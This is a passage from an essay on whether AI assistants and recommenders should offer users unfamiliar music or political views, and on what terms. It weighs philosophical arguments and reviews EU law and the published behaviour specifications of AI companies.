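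The freedom argument therefore most strongly supports disclosure and not obstructing change. It also somewhat supports offers, since people can't look for what they have never heard of. It counts against pressing, which replaces the user's own idea of how she should develop with the company's.

### The argument from responsibility

People who damage something usually have to repair it. If an agent has narrowed someone's tastes, the argument goes, then it owes her help in widening them, even if she wouldn't gain much.

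The argument's weak premise is that the agent narrowed the user's taste. No experiment has yet shown an agent stopping someone's taste from changing, and the listener who gave up on jazz after one bad evening would have done so without an agent. Kanwal and Tran's claim that no option is neutral is also a problem for the argument, because if every policy shapes the user, shaping her can't be what creates the obligation. The agent's effect has to be measured against what she would otherwise have become, and the answer depends on the baseline. Suppose she would have heard jazz by chance on one evening in twenty. An assistant that fills all her evenings with her usual genre has then displaced five jazz sessions per hundred evenings. The figure is ten if the baseline is a radio station that divides its time equally among ten genres, and zero if it is her own record collection, which has no jazz.

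A defender can reply that a company needn't know the exact figure to know that it is above zero, at least for users who get nearly all their music through the assistant. This seems right. But even if the company is shown to owe her a remedy, playing her jazz is only one option. It could also let her clear her history or tell her what it had done.

Responsibility therefore supports the two weaker duties, and it supports offering variety up to roughly the amount that the agent displaced. It creates no duty for an assistant on its first day, when the assistant hasn't yet displaced anything. It also doesn't justify pressing the user to explore, since a debtor can't force repayment on someone who has waived the debt.

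### The argument from role

A shop that sells a customer the same shoes every year has done nothing wrong, but a financial adviser who says nothing while a client keeps all her savings in her employer's shares has probably failed her. The client relies on the adviser to look after her interests, including by raising things she wouldn't think to ask about. Some advisers are fiduciaries, legally required to act loyally for the client and avoid conflicts of interest. If an AI assistant is more like an adviser than a shop, it too owes its user more than doing what they ask promptly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* defends the related view that AI systems should meet standards suited to their social role instead of simply satisfying preferences.

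A playlist may not be advice, though, since someone who asks for music while cooking just wants music. The defender's best reply is that the assistant's role depends on what people rely on it for, which varies by request. Gabriel and colleagues expect people to turn to assistants as counsellors, and for help with long-term plans and life goals. The listener's assistant may therefore be an adviser when she asks whether to have a child, even if it only plays what she requests when she asks for music.

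Loyalty is a harder problem. A fiduciary is supposed to put the client first, but Gabriel and colleagues argue that assistants must respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society. A company that earns more when people listen longer has a conflict of interest, and calling its product an assistant doesn't make the company a fiduciary.

An agent with an advisory role has reason to disclose risks and offer alternatives. A financial adviser should mention the risk of holding one company's shares and suggest other investments, but can't move the client's money without her permission. Some roles also allow the agent to press. A piano teacher can assign scales that a pupil dislikes because the pupil signed up to learn the piano. A listener who asks for help getting into jazz has agreed to something similar, but one who just asks for music has not.

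### When contentment is a reason to leave someone alone

All four arguments assume that a user would benefit from new tastes, and she may not. Someone who has listened to one genre for twenty years hears things in it that someone who samples ten genres never will. In Stigler and Becker's terms, each evening she spends on another genre adds nothing to her skill at the music she loves. Another objection doesn't depend on what she gains. Sunstein quotes the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who worries about people's self-respect when others keep managing their choices for their own good, even if the others are right. A user who has to keep turning down suggestions has a legitimate complaint, even if the suggestions are good.

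Contentment is a weaker reason against exploration when people have come to want only what they could get. The philosopher Jon Elster illustrates this with the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster's concern is that the fox's preference changes without its awareness, unlike that of someone who deliberately learns to want less. A preference like the fox's also tends to reverse when the option becomes available, while one based on experience tends to last.

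The listener could always have played jazz, so avoiding it isn't sour grapes. A closer case is a user who works nights and has told her assistant that she doesn't care for concerts. When her shifts change, the assistant has a good reason to mention concerts one more time.

Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in rural India who didn't protest about their lack of reliable clean water before a government programme reached them. Their acceptance was no reason to leave them without it. Nussbaum's remedy is to guarantee everyone a set of central capabilities, such as bodily health, and let people decide whether to use them. Even for serious deprivation, she favours giving adults real opportunities over making them live in a particular way. Her list includes imagination and play, but listening to only one genre of music hardly deprives someone of either.

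Donald Bruckner defends many adapted preferences as rational, judging them by the person's own appraisal. Someone who comes to love swimming after a knee injury ends her running has adapted to her options and has nothing to correct. Rosa Terlazzo worries that calling people's preferences adaptive can be disrespectful, and proposes an account that sets conditions on the options a person has, not on which one she prefers. This account suits an assistant well, because the assistant can check whether a user has had decent alternatives without judging her taste.

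Contentment is therefore a good reason to leave someone alone if she had real alternatives, knew something about them, and would stand by her preference after learning how it arose. The listener had the alternative but knows nothing about it, so the assistant has a reason to make one informed offer. If she says she is happy as she is, the assistant should accept that.

An assistant should be slower to accept a user's contentment when it benefits the company behind the assistant. If a user says that she no longer needs friends because she has the assistant, her satisfaction is weak evidence that she is doing well. Gabriel and colleagues think relationships with assistants shouldn't rest on unwarranted emotional entanglement. In a case like this, even the duty to disclose may require the assistant to raise an awkward subject.

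### Terms for an offer

The remaining objection is that companies can sell "discovery", even though it sounds like a benefit to the user. In Spotify's Discovery Mode, for example, launched in 2020, artists and labels accept a lower royalty on chosen songs in exchange for a better chance of appearing in some recommendations. Listeners may like the songs, but a service has a reason to judge a song suitable if it earns more from recommending it. Sunstein mentions in a footnote that such self-interest could strengthen the presumption in favour of people's own choices. Companies should therefore not let payment influence which unfamiliar options an agent suggests, and should put any paid promotion elsewhere.

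Exploration isn't paternalistic if the user consents to it, but it matters how the company asks. If exploration is off until someone finds the setting, most people will never use it, just as most employees in Beshears and colleagues' retirement example didn't enrol until their employer enrolled them. If unfamiliar music plays until someone objects, many people will put up with music they never agreed to hear. A sensible compromise is for the agent to offer unfamiliar music by default but play it only if the user agrees. A stated exploration budget then limits how much a user can lose by agreeing.

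Labels and reasons help the user decide, though long explanations may not. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025) argues for letting people learn how a system works by changing something and watching what happens. They would probably learn more from a slider that changed how much unfamiliar music appeared in the next ten tracks than from a page of text.

A listener who tries new music should be able to end the trial easily and have the assistant forget it. If the assistant treats the trial as evidence of her taste, one evening of jazz could bring her weeks of it. Deleting the data won't undo the experience of hearing the music or any taste she has already developed for it.

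Letting users set their own goals seems the most respectful option, but *Recommended Selves* raises the question of whether more control might keep people from identifying their second-order desires. If someone asks for ten random cooking articles a day, the recommender doesn't need to compare her with other users, so she can't learn anything from such a comparison. Her goals also come from her current tastes. User-set goals therefore work best when the agent also occasionally offers things the user didn't think to ask for.

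Some of these terms can partly replace one another, but nothing makes up for a sponsor's hidden interest or a refusal the assistant ignores.

### One policy for music and another for politics

The assistant could ask the listener once whether she would like some music from outside her usual genre. If she agrees, it plays jazz in every third session until she has heard five, stops early if two of them fail, and switches only if she wants to. Spreading out the trials lowers the average gain over 100 sessions from about 6.6 points to 5.9, not counting the trials saved by stopping early. That loss is small and worth accepting to avoid giving her five unfamiliar sessions in a row.

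If her liking for jazz has to grow, five sessions are too few. In the earlier example, she is still behind after five. The assistant shouldn't impose a longer run of disappointing evenings on her, but she can choose one by asking for a longer course.

Her political and moral views need a different policy:

| Term | Music | Political and moral views |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | A setting she can change at any time | Her own question, each time |
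| Budget | Up to five sessions in the next hundred | No scheduled trials |
| Basis for choosing | Her history and that of similar listeners | The question, whatever her history |
| Label and reason | Outside her usual listening, but similar people liked it | Which points are in dispute, and why |
| Reversal | She can delete the trials from her record | She can delete any views she has told it |
| User-set goal | A longer course in jazz | The best case against her own view |
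| Sponsor | None | None |

An agent has reason to explore less in politics than in music, even though being able to revise one's politics surely matters more than being able to revise a playlist. A listener can tell fairly reliably whether she enjoyed an evening of jazz, and five sessions are roughly enough to settle whether she likes it. But however many good arguments for the other party she reads, she can't tell from her enjoyment whether they are correct.

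The choice of direction also matters more for political views than for music, where little depends on whether an assistant suggests jazz or folk. An assistant that decides which political views a user ought to hear more of has made a political decision, and one company may be making the same decision for millions of voters. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, seven weeks of X's algorithmic feed shifted people's priorities in one direction.

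The safest rule is to choose the range of views based on the question, not the person asking. Anyone who asks whether rent control works should get the same evidence and main positions. An auditor could check this by asking the question from two accounts with opposite political histories. Under this rule, the assistant also doesn't need to infer or store the user's politics.

The same distinction applies to moral views. Sunstein mentions an enthusiastic meat-eater who comes to love salad and despise meat. An assistant that plans her dinners can suggest a salad just as it would suggest a jazz track, but it shouldn't argue against eating meat unprompted. If she asks whether eating meat is wrong, it owes her the strongest arguments on each side, including the ones she won't like.

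This policy fits how people seem to use assistants. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzes 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations in its consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. More often, people asked for things that would help them decide, such as where a candidate stands.

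The drawback of offering unfamiliar political views only on request is that a user who never asks won't hear any from her assistant. That is acceptable while she also hears from newspapers, relatives and election campaigns. If assistants became most people's main source of news, there would be a stronger case for offering such views unasked, but also more danger in letting a company choose them.

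### What the law requires and what companies promise

*Beyond Algorethics* (2025) describes the EU's Digital Services Act as making user autonomy a fundamental design principle for platforms. The Act's rules on recommenders are narrower. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. All but the smallest platforms must explain in their terms and conditions the main factors that determine their recommendations, and how users can change the settings if the platform allows it.

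These rules let people opt out of a personalised feed and require some disclosure, though in a document that few people read. They don't require anyone to offer unfamiliar options. A feed without profiling might show what is newest or most popular, and the listener could scroll through it for a year without coming across any jazz. The rules cover platforms that spread users' content to the public, so they may not apply to a private assistant or a service that streams licensed recordings.

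The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which could go further. In 2025 it consulted the public on manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation, and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The Act would become law only if the European Parliament and the member states then agreed on a text.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. One of its five values is now human agency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) defines as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. The model may raise overlooked consequences and help a user reflect, but it mustn't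 treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made. Mowshowitz adds that the model should check with the user when there is a new opportunity she might want. Together these rules come close to requiring an assistant to offer such opportunities, and they rule out playing jazz because the assistant predicts she will be grateful later.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes a commitment to optimise responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" leaves OpenAI to judge which time is beneficial. The document also separates defaults that can adapt to context, such as tone, from those that only an explicit instruction can override, such as objectivity. This resembles the difference between the two policies above. An assistant may infer a user's taste from hints, but it shouldn't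 change its account of the facts to suit her politics.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is the company's final authority on how its Claude models should think and behave. The January 2026 version says that Claude should respect people's choices, give weight to their long-term flourishing and not optimise for engagement or reliance. It says that whether reliance is acceptable depends largely on whether the person would endorse it on reflection. That standard is reasonable for help with coding but weaker for tastes and values, since people often endorse whichever ones they end up with. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

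Neither company promises regular exploration, and one of OpenAI's new rules makes disclosure harder. As Mowshowitz describes the rule, the model should use what it knows about a user silently or naturally where possible, without overgeneralising or overriding the details of her request. This makes conversation smoother, but the listener can get her usual genre every evening without learning why. The agent could fix this by occasionally telling her, for example, that 96 of her last 100 sessions came from one genre and asking whether she wants to keep it that way.
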